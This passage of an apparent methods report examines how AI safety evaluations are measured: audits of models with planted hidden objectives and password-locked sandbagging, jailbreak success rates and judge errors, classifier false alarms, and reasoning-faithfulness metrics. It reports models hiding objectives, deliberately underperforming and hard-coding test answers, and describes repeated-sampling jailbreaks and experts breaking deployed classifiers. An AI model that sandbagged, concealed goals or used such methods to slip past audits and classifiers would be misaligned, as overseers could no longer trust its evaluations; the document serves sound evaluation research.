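| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a firing mean the concept is present? | P(concept present \| feature active) | Firings of every strength |
| Does the feature fire when the concept is present? | P(feature active \| concept present) | A separate sample of texts containing the concept |
| Is the feature needed for the behaviour? | How often the behaviour stops when the feature is removed | Runs that show the behaviour |
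| Is the feature enough for the behaviour? | How often the behaviour appears when the feature is activated | Runs that don't show the behaviour |

Absorption can make removal tests misleading as well as detection tests. Removing a general mathematics feature may leave the model's ability to do algebra intact because a separate algebra feature is still active. An auditor might then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use its representation of mathematics.

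Activation tests can mislead in the opposite way, because an artificial boost may be much stronger than anything that happens in normal use. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried to make models more honest by adding a direction to their activations, calculated from the difference between honest and dishonest responses. The altered models often admitted to misalignment that they did not have, so an admission produced this way is weak evidence that the model has the fault.

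### Finding an objective that somebody planted

Researchers can measure the recall of a whole audit by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in the reward models that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four teams found the objective, but with so few teams, the true success rate for that model could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

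*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat the audit many times. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. The four versions differ in the methods used to instil the behaviour and to stop the model from disclosing it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and submits ten guesses. The audit succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour.

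The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The rate rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, and honesty steering, the boost described above, lowered the rate to 22.3%.

A tool can reveal useful evidence even when the agent using it has a low success rate. In one group of models, giving the agent sparse autoencoder features raised its success at finding hidden opposition to AI regulation from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16. On a model that cheated by hard-coding the answers to programming tests, the features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The audit's recall depends on whether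 the tool reveals evidence and whether the agent understands it.

Recall also depends on how the model acquired the behaviour. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with the combination of methods that was easiest to audit and 22.2% on those trained with the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which group better resembles a model that acquired a hidden objective by accident, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of recall for such a model.

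All these success rates estimate P(found | planted). Someone auditing an unknown model gets a report and needs P(present | reported). *AuditBench* is a poor guide to this because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour and the agent must always make ten guesses. Even a successful audit may contain nine wrong guesses. If each success included one right guess, the best tool's guesses would be right only 5.8% of the time. Some of the other guesses might still describe real faults, since the researchers did not remove Llama's existing quirks.

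The same procedure would also produce ten guesses on a clean model. An agent that always submitted the same ten common faults might score some successes without investigating. Running the agent on the original Llama would show how often its guesses include flattery or invented citations when nobody has planted them.

### Clean models and false alarms

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included clean controls in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, and they contrast this with Marks and colleagues' earlier game. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The rest were benign but could have harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the underperforming models from their transcripts, responses to prompts and internal activity.

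| | Auditors flagged it | Auditors did not flag it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underperforming model | 1 | 1 |
| Benign model | 3 | 0 |

The auditors flagged one of the two underperforming models and all three benign ones. Their recall was 50%, but only one of their four flags was correct. That precision of 25% is lower than the 40% expected from picking models at random. Without the benign models, the recall would have been the only result, and the audit would have looked like a partial success.

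Probes correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model, but they also responded to the harmless quirks. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models to full performance and revealed the one the auditors had missed. This training sometimes improved benign models too, so improvement alone didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

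Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are far too few to estimate an error rate precisely. They also built the benign models to look suspicious, so auditors would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary benign models. Still, the game shows that an audit can find a planted fault and yet fail to distinguish faulty models from clean ones.

Unmodified models can cause false alarms too. Cooney and colleagues asked the original Llama 3.3 70B about four of the behaviours in *AuditBench*, none of which it had been trained to show. It falsely confessed on 7 or 8 of the 40 questions about each behaviour (17.5% or 20%). Two Qwen models did so on at most one in 40. An auditor who treats a confession as proof would therefore make many more mistakes with Llama, the model on which *AuditBench* bases its main results, than with the Qwen models.

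Cooney and colleagues also asked their trained models control questions. For example, they asked a model with a secret about the user's gender whether it knew the user's age or hair colour. These questions show whether a detector responds to the lie itself or to any question about hidden knowledge. They can't replace clean models, because training may have changed how the model answers all such questions.

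The false alarm rate can matter as much as recall. Suppose one in ten audited models has a hidden objective, and an audit finds it in 58% of those models. If the audit also reports a hidden objective in 5% of clean models, 56% of its reports are correct, but if it does so in 30% of them, only 18% are. A study with no clean models can't distinguish these two audits, and a study with a handful can't do so reliably. Even if auditors raised no false alarms on three clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 63%.

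## Red-teaming: attack success, flagged conversations and clean results

An audit like the sandbagging game ends with a verdict on each model, but red-teaming more often ends with an attack success rate. Read literally, this is the share of attacks that work. Researchers also use the term for the share of harmful requests that the model eventually answered, and sometimes for the share of systems that somebody broke at least once.

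Suppose a red team sends 100 harmful requests to each of five models, ten times each. Of the 5,000 attempts, 150 succeed. The successes are spread over 75 of the 500 request-model pairs, and every model fails at least once.

| What counts as one case | Successes | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attempt | 150 of 5,000 | 3% |
| A request put to one model | 75 of 500 | 15% |
| A model | 5 of 5 | 100% |

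The 3% describes an attacker who gets one try at a request, and the 15% an attacker who gets ten. Readers can't convert one into the other without the counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts, or 1.2%, had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The card doesn't give the number of such responses among all 1,640. If one was enough to count a prompt, the total was between 4 and 20, so the rate per response is between 0.2% and 1.2%.

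### Comparing two attack success rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, which they don't if one method gets far more attempts than the other. The measurements must also be accurate, which depends on the choice of requests and the judge.

One of their cases fails the first condition. Huang and colleagues had reported that their own attack method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for a rival method. Their method produced 392 responses to each request, from which a scoring model chose the most promising, while the rival method produced one. If each response has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K responses is

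1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>

If each response has only a 1% chance of success, 392 responses include at least one success 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore weak evidence of which method works better per attempt.

The average success rate for one attempt isn't enough to predict the rate for many. A model that always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest has the same single-attempt rate as one that complies with every request 20% of the time. After 49 attempts at each request, the first model's rate is still 20%, while the second's is practically 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they repeated Huang and colleagues' experiment. Making the model's sampling more random left the single-attempt rate at around 20%, except at the most extreme settings. The best-of-49 rate rose because more requests now had a small chance of success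 instead of almost none.

They also sent 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any attack method, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that used the same requests, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88% on that model with about 50 attempts, although with a different judge. Researchers who allow an attack method many attempts should therefore compare it with plain requests repeated just as often.

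But not all of those successes were safety failures. The 160 requests include questions such as how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear breach of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. A high success rate in that category mostly measures how often models answer borderline or allowed requests.

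*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reversed the ranking of two attack methods on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, by changing how many tries each method had. Method A led by 64% to 32% when it could run five searches of up to five rounds each and method B had a single response. With one search for A and five responses for B, B led by 66% to 16%. Cutting A's searches also gave it fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

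Making the same number of attempts on two systems doesn't make their attack success rates comparable if the judge makes different errors on each, as in Fiedler's biology comparison. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured success rates would still be 46% and 60% if the judge detected 76% of real successes and counted 16% of failures as successes on the first system, but detected 90% of successes and miscounted 30% of failures on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed which of two models had the higher measured rate. With a rule-based judge, one attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were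 64% and 36%.

A judge's false positives inflate the per-request attack success rate more when each request gets many attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each, even if the model never complied.

Some judges are much worse than that. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successes, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that the pattern-matching scorers that come with most such tools have a sensitivity of about 90% and a false positive rate of about 30% on modern models. If 5% of attempts succeed, a scorer with these rates reports a 33% success rate, and only 14% of its reported successes are real.

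### Compliance and useful harm

Even a correctly identified success may be of no use to the attacker. The chance that an attack produces useful harmful output is the product of two rates:

P(useful output | attack) = P(model complies | attack) × P(output is useful | model complies)

Many early studies measured only compliance, by checking that the response contained no refusal phrases. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tested this method against human judgment. Five people rated the harmfulness of 1,361 responses, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases overrated the responses by 0.48 on average. It also tended to rank attack methods in the wrong order, and its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. The paper's two graders give a refusal zero and score other responses on how specific and convincing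 they are. Their rankings had correlations of 0.85 and 0.90 with the human ranking.

Souly and colleagues suspected that attacks make models less capable as well as less likely to refuse. To separate the two effects, they applied 37 attack methods to a model without safety training, which answered even without an attack. The methods that best overcame refusals in other models tended to lower both the quality of this model's answers and GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions.

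Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more precisely. Few people can tell whether an answer about weapons is any good, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in biology and mathematics, and then attacked them. They recorded how often the model answered at all, and how often its answers were correct when it did. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

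tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when the model answers) / original accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 94% of the grade-school mathematics problems. Under one attack, the tax was 91%, so the model answered only about 8% correctly. Other attacks had almost no tax, and the researchers found no apparent correlation between an attack's success rate and its tax.

An attack that gets an answer in 99% of attempts, with 8% of those answers correct, produces a correct answer in about 8% of attempts. A second attack that gets an answer in only 20% of attempts, with 90% of those answers correct, produces a correct answer in 18%. The second attack would look five times weaker in a ranking by compliance, although it produces correct answers more than twice as often. It is also more dangerous when used by someone who can't check the answers, because nearly all of them are right.

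Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal across eight attack methods and three small models. The method that ranked first by absence of refusal phrases, at 96.0%, ranked last by usefulness, at 2.7%. They read its 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely restated the request. The method that ranked first by usefulness, at 52.7%, ranked seventh by absence of refusal phrases. Its usefulness score may be inflated, because the model that graded usefulness also helped construct its attacks. Repetition widened the gap between the two measures. When the researchers sent Llama 2 each of 50 plain requests 100 times, every request had at least one response without a refusal phrase, but only half were graded a success for usefulness, and a rough check by hand gave 42%.

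How evaluators treat refusals can also distort tests of whether a model can identify hazards. In *BioFirewall* (2026), where models screen biological sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences. If evaluators leave out the refusals, they measure detection only on the sequences the model was willing to examine. If they count refusals as hazard calls, they credit the model with hazards it may never have identified. The choice changes the true positive rate by an order of magnitude.

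The difference between compliance and useful harm may be much smaller for recent models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 attacks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using harmless biology and science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy under attack, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning effort, lost only 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability across three sizes of Llama model. The two studies calculate slightly different rates, since Zhu and colleagues divide correct answers by all questions, not just the ones the model answered. Any refusals would raise the measured loss, so Opus's loss on the questions it answered could be even lower than 7.7%.

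Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on attacks making a model's output worse when arguing that the model is safe. Attacks still reduce output quality in some cases, however. The loss was larger on questions that require more reasoning, and it averaged 40% in a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task.

### Flags when harmful conversations are rare

Developers also run classifiers on real conversations to catch attacks that work. If a classifier has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%, its precision still depends heavily on what fraction of the conversations are harmful.

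| Harmful conversations | Correct flags per million conversations | False flags per million conversations | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |

If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, more than 98% of flags are wrong. Better recall would hardly help, because a classifier that caught all 100 harmful conversations in a million would still have a precision of 2.0%. To make half of the flags correct at 95% recall, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 1 in 10,500.

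Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. Under reasonable assumptions, such software is limited more by its false alarm rate than by the share of intrusions it detects. In a journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson adds that the required false alarm rate may sometimes be unattainably low. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models that look for hidden intentions, such as political slant, in other models' responses. GPT-4.1's high precision depended on a test set with many such cases, and its precision collapsed when they made up 5% of the responses.

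Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. An earlier system had flagged 0.38%, but a later version of that older design flagged only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of the improvement.

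The researchers don't report precision, but it can't exceed the base rate of harmful queries divided by the flag rate. The system flags 500 queries per million. If 100 per million are harmful, at most 100 of the 500 flags can be correct, or 20%. If only 10 per million are harmful, the limit is 2%. A precision of 20% may be acceptable when a flag only blocks one answer, but it would be far too low for closing accounts automatically.

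The system works in two stages, which helps with rare harms. A probe on the model's activations uses little compute, so it monitors all traffic and forwards about 5.5% of it to a more accurate classifier. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 is harmful and the probe forwards nearly all of those. Then about 1 in 550 of the queries that reach the classifier is harmful, about 18 times the base rate in all traffic.

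A single false positive rate can also hide large differences between users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier system, reports a rate of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. Professional chemists would probably get many more false positives than the average user, so a flag on one of their conversations would be weaker evidence of harm unless they also made harmful requests more often.

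### When a search finds nothing

Suppose 20% of systems have a serious flaw, and a red team finds 60% of such flaws and never reports one that isn't there. Of 1,000 systems, 200 are flawed, and the red team finds 120 of them. The other 80 pass along with the 800 sound systems, so 80 of the 880 that pass are flawed. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a serious flaw from 20% to 9%. If the red team found 95% of flaws, a clean result would lower it to 1.2%.

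The calculation requires the search's recall. Kaur recommends measuring it with a positive control, a model known to have the flaw, and notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the recall. The planted-objective audits measure recall this way. Even these audits can overestimate it, because a model that realises it is being tested may hide a flaw that the control model would have shown.

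The search must also succeed less often on acceptable systems. In one of Kaur's examples, a procedure draws out harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. In another, the rates are 90% and 85%. If 20% of models are unsafe, a clean result reduces the probability that a model is unsafe to 2.7% with the first procedure but only to 14% with the second. An attack success rate measured on unsafe models alone would be 90% for both.

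When red-teamers run many separate trials and none fails, a simple rule limits the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

Zero failures in 300 trials gives an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Kaur credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983. Zero failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, gives a limit of 0.57%.

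Under the rule, if the failure rate were 1% or higher, a clean result would occur at most 5% of the time. Reading this as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 1% is confusion of the inverse.

A limit of 1% is also too loose for many purposes, since it allows up to 10,000 failures per million conversations. If a model fails once in 1,000 prompts, it has a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure. If it fails once in 10,000, the chance is 95%, and the evaluator would need about 30,000 prompts to bring that down to 5%.

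Kaur argues that clean results are still good evidence about common failures. Suppose a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time. A clean run on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Even a run with one failure is about 7 times as likely at the lower rate, because a 1% failure rate should produce about five failures. But if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower one.

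### Why adaptive attackers break the rule

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and that they represent the conditions of real use. Even ordinary benchmarks don't fully meet either assumption. Many prompts are variations on one template, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between their results, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1.9%.

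The test prompts may also differ from what users write. Kaur compared two common benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but not how well they represent real attacks, for which Kaur knows of no large public collection.

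Adaptive attackers violate both assumptions. They use each response to choose the next attempt, so their attempts are not independent. They also search for an input that works, and once they find one, they can reuse and share it. A failure that occurs once in a million random prompts can then happen as often as attackers like.

Kaur handles the lack of independence by counting a whole campaign as one trial. An expert who makes 300 attempts, each informed by the last, has run one trial, and a second would require a fresh start with a different operator. Ten clean campaigns would put an upper bound of about 26% on the success rate of such campaigns, and the bound would apply only to attackers with similar skill, time and tools.

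Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers paid through a bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to an earlier two-stage version of the safeguard. None found a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single strategy that gets answers to all the target questions about as detailed as an unprotected model's. The rule of three, if applied to the queries, would give an upper bound of about 1 in 190,000 on the success rate. But experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

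The final system also passed, with no universal jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. This is good evidence that it resists people of similar skill who spend similar effort. Zhu and colleagues later tested an automated attack on Anthropic's deployed classifiers with 25 harmful biology prompts. Between 92% and 100% got through, depending on the model. They counted every exchange the classifier didn't block, including any in which the model itself refused, so the share that produced useful harmful answers may be lower.

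## When pooling or selecting results reverses a comparison

An attack success rate combines, or pools, results from many kinds of request, and a disclosure rate pools results from many kinds of cue. Pooling can change which of two systems appears to do better, even when every underlying count is correct.

Suppose an evaluator tests models A and B with open cues, such as a professor's opinion, and hidden cues, such as a mark beside one of the options. Each model changes its answer 100 times because of a cue, and the evaluator counts how many of those answers disclose the cue.

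| Answers that disclosed the cue | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open cues | 63 of 90 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Hidden cues | 2 of 10 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All cues | 65 of 100 (65%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

B discloses more often than A on both kinds of cue, but A's overall rate is 25 points higher. This is a Simpson's reversal, in which a comparison points one way within every group and the other way in the pooled results. The name comes from a 1951 paper by Simpson, although *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) notes that Pearson and Yule had mentioned similar effects around 1900.

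The overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the model's influenced answers:

overall rate = share of open cues × rate on open cues + share of hidden cues × rate on hidden cues

The overall disclosure rate is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65% for A and 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% for B. A's mix of cues gives it a 35-point advantage, because its share of open cues is 0.7 higher and each model discloses open cues 50 points more often than hidden ones. A's lower rates on each kind of cue reduce that advantage by 10 points. A reversal could not occur if both models had the same mix. With half open and half hidden cues, B would lead by 55% to 45%.

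Pooling can also create a difference that no group shows, which *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) calls Yule's association paradox. Or it can hide a difference that some groups show. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to reduce one kind of bias made other kinds worse. The pooled results showed no such harm, but splitting them by context revealed significant harm on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

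The mix often makes little difference. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, for 15 language models, which changed the models' scores but not their ranking.

### Pooling the cues for Gemini and DeepSeek-R1

Pooling the published disclosure rates for Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 across cues can produce a similar reversal. Chua and Evans report each cue separately, so the pooled rates below are calculated from their switch and disclosure rates, assuming 1,000 questions for each cue.

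| Cue | Gemini: switches | Gemini: disclosed | DeepSeek-R1: switches | DeepSeek-R1: disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professor's opinion | 81 | 68.2% | 187 | 59.4% |
| Black square beside an option | 216 | 35.0% | 129 | 25.2% |
| White square beside an option | 144 | 31.7% | 82 | 22.2% |
| Long argument for an option | 138 | 47.4% | 105 | 34.1% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 218 | 48.8% | 95 | 25.4% |
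| User asks "Are you sure?" | 309 | 0% | 45 | 0% |
| All six | 1,106 | 31.5% | 643 | 34.5% |

Gemini has the higher rate on five cues and ties at zero on the sixth, yet DeepSeek has the higher pooled rate. The "Are you sure?" cue accounts for 28% of Gemini's switches and only 7% of DeepSeek's. The professor cue, which both models disclose at the highest rate, accounts for 7% of Gemini's switches and 29% of DeepSeek's.

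The table leaves out a seventh cue, in which the researchers insert an answer into the conversation as if the model had already given it. DeepSeek disclosed this cue in 6.4% of its switched answers. Gemini disclosed it in none, but it switched only about 22 times, so its true rate could be as high as 13%. With all seven cues, the pooled rates are nearly equal, at 30.9% for Gemini and 31.0% for DeepSeek.

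The recalculation is seriously limited because the number of questions was not equal. For "Are you sure?", the published margins of error imply about 1,900 questions for Gemini and about 570 for DeepSeek, compared with 1,100 to 1,250 for each model on the other five cues. Using those estimates would widen DeepSeek's pooled lead to about 36% against 27%.

A bigger problem is that the reversal depends on one doubtful figure. Chua and Evans give Gemini's switch rate for "Are you sure?" as 30.9% in one table and 0.0% in another. The second table also includes questions where the cue agreed with the model's original answer, but this can't explain the discrepancy, because the rates for DeepSeek and Qwen on this cue are the same in both tables. If 0.0% is right, Gemini leads the pooled comparison by 43.7% to 34.5% and there is no reversal. The calculation is therefore poor evidence about these two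 models, though it still illustrates well how pooling works.

The best summary also depends on its purpose. An evaluator comparing how readily the models disclose cues could weight the six cues equally, which puts Gemini ahead of DeepSeek by 38.5% to 27.7%. Someone worried about hidden influence needs a joint rate, the share of all questions on which a cue changed the answer and the model did not disclose it. That rate is 12.6% for Gemini and 7.0% for DeepSeek. Gemini's rate would be 7.5% if it had never switched its answer on the "Are you sure?" cue. Gemini has the higher joint rate, despite disclosing more readily when a cue changes its answer, because the cues in this test change its answer more often.

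### Selecting on success

Pooling combines groups that an evaluator might have kept apart. Selection removes some of the runs, and it can reverse a comparison too.

Suppose a model answers 400 questions, and the answers to half of them leaked into its training data. Its reasoning is sound equally often in both halves, and it succeeds whenever its reasoning is sound or the answer leaked.

| | Answer leaked | Answer not leaked |
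| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound reasoning | 100 runs, all succeed | 100 runs, all succeed |
| Unsound reasoning | 100 runs, all succeed | 100 runs, none succeed |

Half of all runs in each column are sound. Among the successes, half of the runs with leaked answers are sound, compared with all of the runs without them. An evaluator who inspects only successes might conclude that leaked answers make the model reason badly, although in this example they have no effect on its reasoning.

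Looking only at successes can even reverse the comparison. If 120 of the 200 runs with leaked answers used sound reasoning, sound reasoning would be more common with a leak than without one (60% against 50%), but among the successes it would look much less common (60% against 100%).

This effect is known as Berkson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) describes it as a false association between two independent variables that appears when someone selects on a collider, meaning something that both of them affect. For two independent causes of success, the odds ratio between them among the successes is

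success rate with both × success rate with neither / (success rate with only the first × success rate with only the second)

A ratio below 1 means a negative association. The ratio is about 0.15 if the success rate is 95% when both causes are present, 80% when only one is, and 10% when neither is. If success usually required both causes, the ratio could be above 1, which would make the false association positive.

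P(G|S) is still useful to someone deciding whether to trust a finished answer. That person should trust a success more if the answer could not have leaked. But it is a mistake to use a difference in P(G|S) as evidence of what makes reasoning sound.

### An unfaithfulness measure that tracked accuracy

A measure of the reasoning process can also depend on success even when no one has removed the failures. Lanham and colleagues used an easily computed measure of unfaithfulness alongside their editing tests, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. If the answer rarely changes, the model may not have needed its reasoning. By this measure, a 13-billion-parameter model was more faithful than both smaller and larger ones.

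Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, applied the measure to three families of open models. Two correct answers to the same multiple-choice question have to match, so accurate models tend to look unfaithful. If a model's accuracy is a₀ without reasoning and a₁ with it, the share of matching answers must be at least

a₀ + a₁ − 1

On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, Llama 2 70B was about 92% accurate both with and without reasoning. At least 84% of its answers therefore had to be the same in both conditions, and 92% were. On the algebra problems in AQuA, it was 26% accurate without reasoning and 35% with it, which is too low to force any overlap, and 39% of its answers matched. The model looks far less faithful on the science questions, and much of that difference comes from its higher accuracy on them.

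Weak models' answers can match for a different reason, which is that small models tend to favour one letter whatever the question. Pythia 70M, a very small model, gave the same answer with and without reasoning on 99.6% of AQuA problems, although only a quarter of its answers were correct. On TruthfulQA, where the correct option was always A in the original data, it scored 100% without reasoning. After the researchers shuffled the options, that accuracy fell to 26%.

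To correct for this habit, Bentham and colleagues divided the share of matching answers by how often the model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. A model that always chooses A then scores about 1. A capable model chooses the right answer in its new position, so with four options it keeps the same letter only about a quarter of the time. If 92% of its answers match, it scores about 3.7.

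After this correction, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation across models and tasks, up from 2.5% for the raw measure. The raw measure had hidden this relationship by combining weak models that matched out of habit with strong models that matched because they were right.

Bentham and colleagues advise against using changed answers to measure faithfulness. They suggest that a large model may know the information in its reasoning steps well enough to answer without writing the steps down, but they don't show that accurate models reason faithfully.

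One obvious remedy, comparing only correct answers, selects on an outcome. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) used it as one check in *The Reliance Hypothesis*. They asked four small models the same questions in eight languages, altered the models' reasoning, and measured how far each model's probability for its original answer fell. On questions that test knowledge, replacing one word with its opposite lowered that probability more in languages with less text available for training. When they kept only correct answers, this trend was half as strong and no longer statistically significant.

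The original trend may have partly reflected lower accuracy in those languages. But selecting only correct answers could also have weakened a real trend, if the correct answers in those languages were mostly ones the model could recall without reasoning. The restricted results are consistent with both explanations. The results had also been selected earlier, because the models produced a usable chain of thought and answer for 97% of questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba.

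### Reasoning length within and across questions

Wrong answers tend to come with long reasoning. Thinking for longer may cause mistakes, or harder questions could produce both the length and the errors. To separate these explanations, researchers can compare several responses to the same question.

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten responses per question from two small reasoning models on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets. Across questions on MATH, response length correlated negatively with accuracy, at −0.68 for one model and −0.72 for the other. Wrong responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000.

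Among responses to the same question, the relationship between length and accuracy was weaker and had a different shape. Su and colleagues ranked each question's ten responses by length. On MATH, accuracy was highest for the shortest response with one model and for the second-shortest with the other. On GSM8K, it was highest for the second-shortest with one model and for the fourth-shortest with the other. Accuracy still fell as responses grew long.

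A limit of 8,000 tokens may have made length look more harmful than it is. Some responses probably reached the limit before giving an answer, which would make long responses wrong more often both within and across questions.

A formula in *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) shows how a pooled correlation combines the two comparisons. If half or more of the variation lies between questions, the pooled result may say little about responses to the same question:

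pooled correlation = η<sub>X</sub>η<sub>Y</sub> × between-group correlation + √[(1 − η<sub>X</sub>²)(1 − η<sub>Y</sub>²)] × within-group correlation

Here η<sub>X</sub>² and η<sub>Y</sub>² are the shares of the variance in each quantity that lie between groups. In one of the paper's examples, both shares are about 75%, the correlation between group averages is −1.00, and the correlation within groups is +0.63. The pooled correlation is then about 0.75 × (−1.00) + 0.25 × 0.63, or −0.6, which has the opposite sign to the correlation within groups.

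Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, sampled 16 responses per question from ten reasoning models and subtracted each question's average before calculating correlations. Shorter responses were still more accurate for most models, so this adjustment did not reverse the relationship between length and accuracy, and question difficulty doesn't explain all of it.

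They also measured how much of each response reviewed earlier steps. In the raw results for the hardest mathematics questions, more reviewing went with higher accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but two other models showed no consistent pattern. Among responses to the same question, most of the ten models were less accurate when they reviewed more, though Claude remained an exception in mathematics. On science questions, Claude showed no significant correlation overall, but one appeared among the hard graduate-level questions. That subgroup result needs some caution, because testing many subgroups will produce a few significant results by chance.

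The method leaves out questions that a model always or never answers correctly, much as the eligibility filters in hint tests drop problems on which the hint has no effect. The findings therefore apply to questions the model sometimes answers correctly. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length matters most on these questions. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions and low on the hardest ones at nearly every length.

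Even comparing responses to the same question doesn't show that length causes errors, because a model that takes a wrong turn may then write more. Feng and colleagues tested this idea by measuring the share of reasoning steps in branches that the model later abandoned. When they removed these branches from incorrect responses and let the model continue, accuracy rose substantially. This suggests that failed attempts mislead later reasoning, and that length is partly a sign of them. Su and colleagues trained a model to prefer shorter responses whether or not they were correct. Its responses became much shorter while its accuracy stayed acceptable, a far smaller benefit than a developer might expect from the correlation of −0.7.

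A trend between groups can still be real even if it disappears within each group. Resck and colleagues found that models depended more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident. The correlation was −0.97 between the language averages, but within each language it averaged −0.01. The researchers attribute this to models knowing less in some languages, which affects both their average confidence there and how often they need their reasoning. On knowledge questions, changing one word of the reasoning affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, but the size of the effect, when there was one, did not differ significantly.

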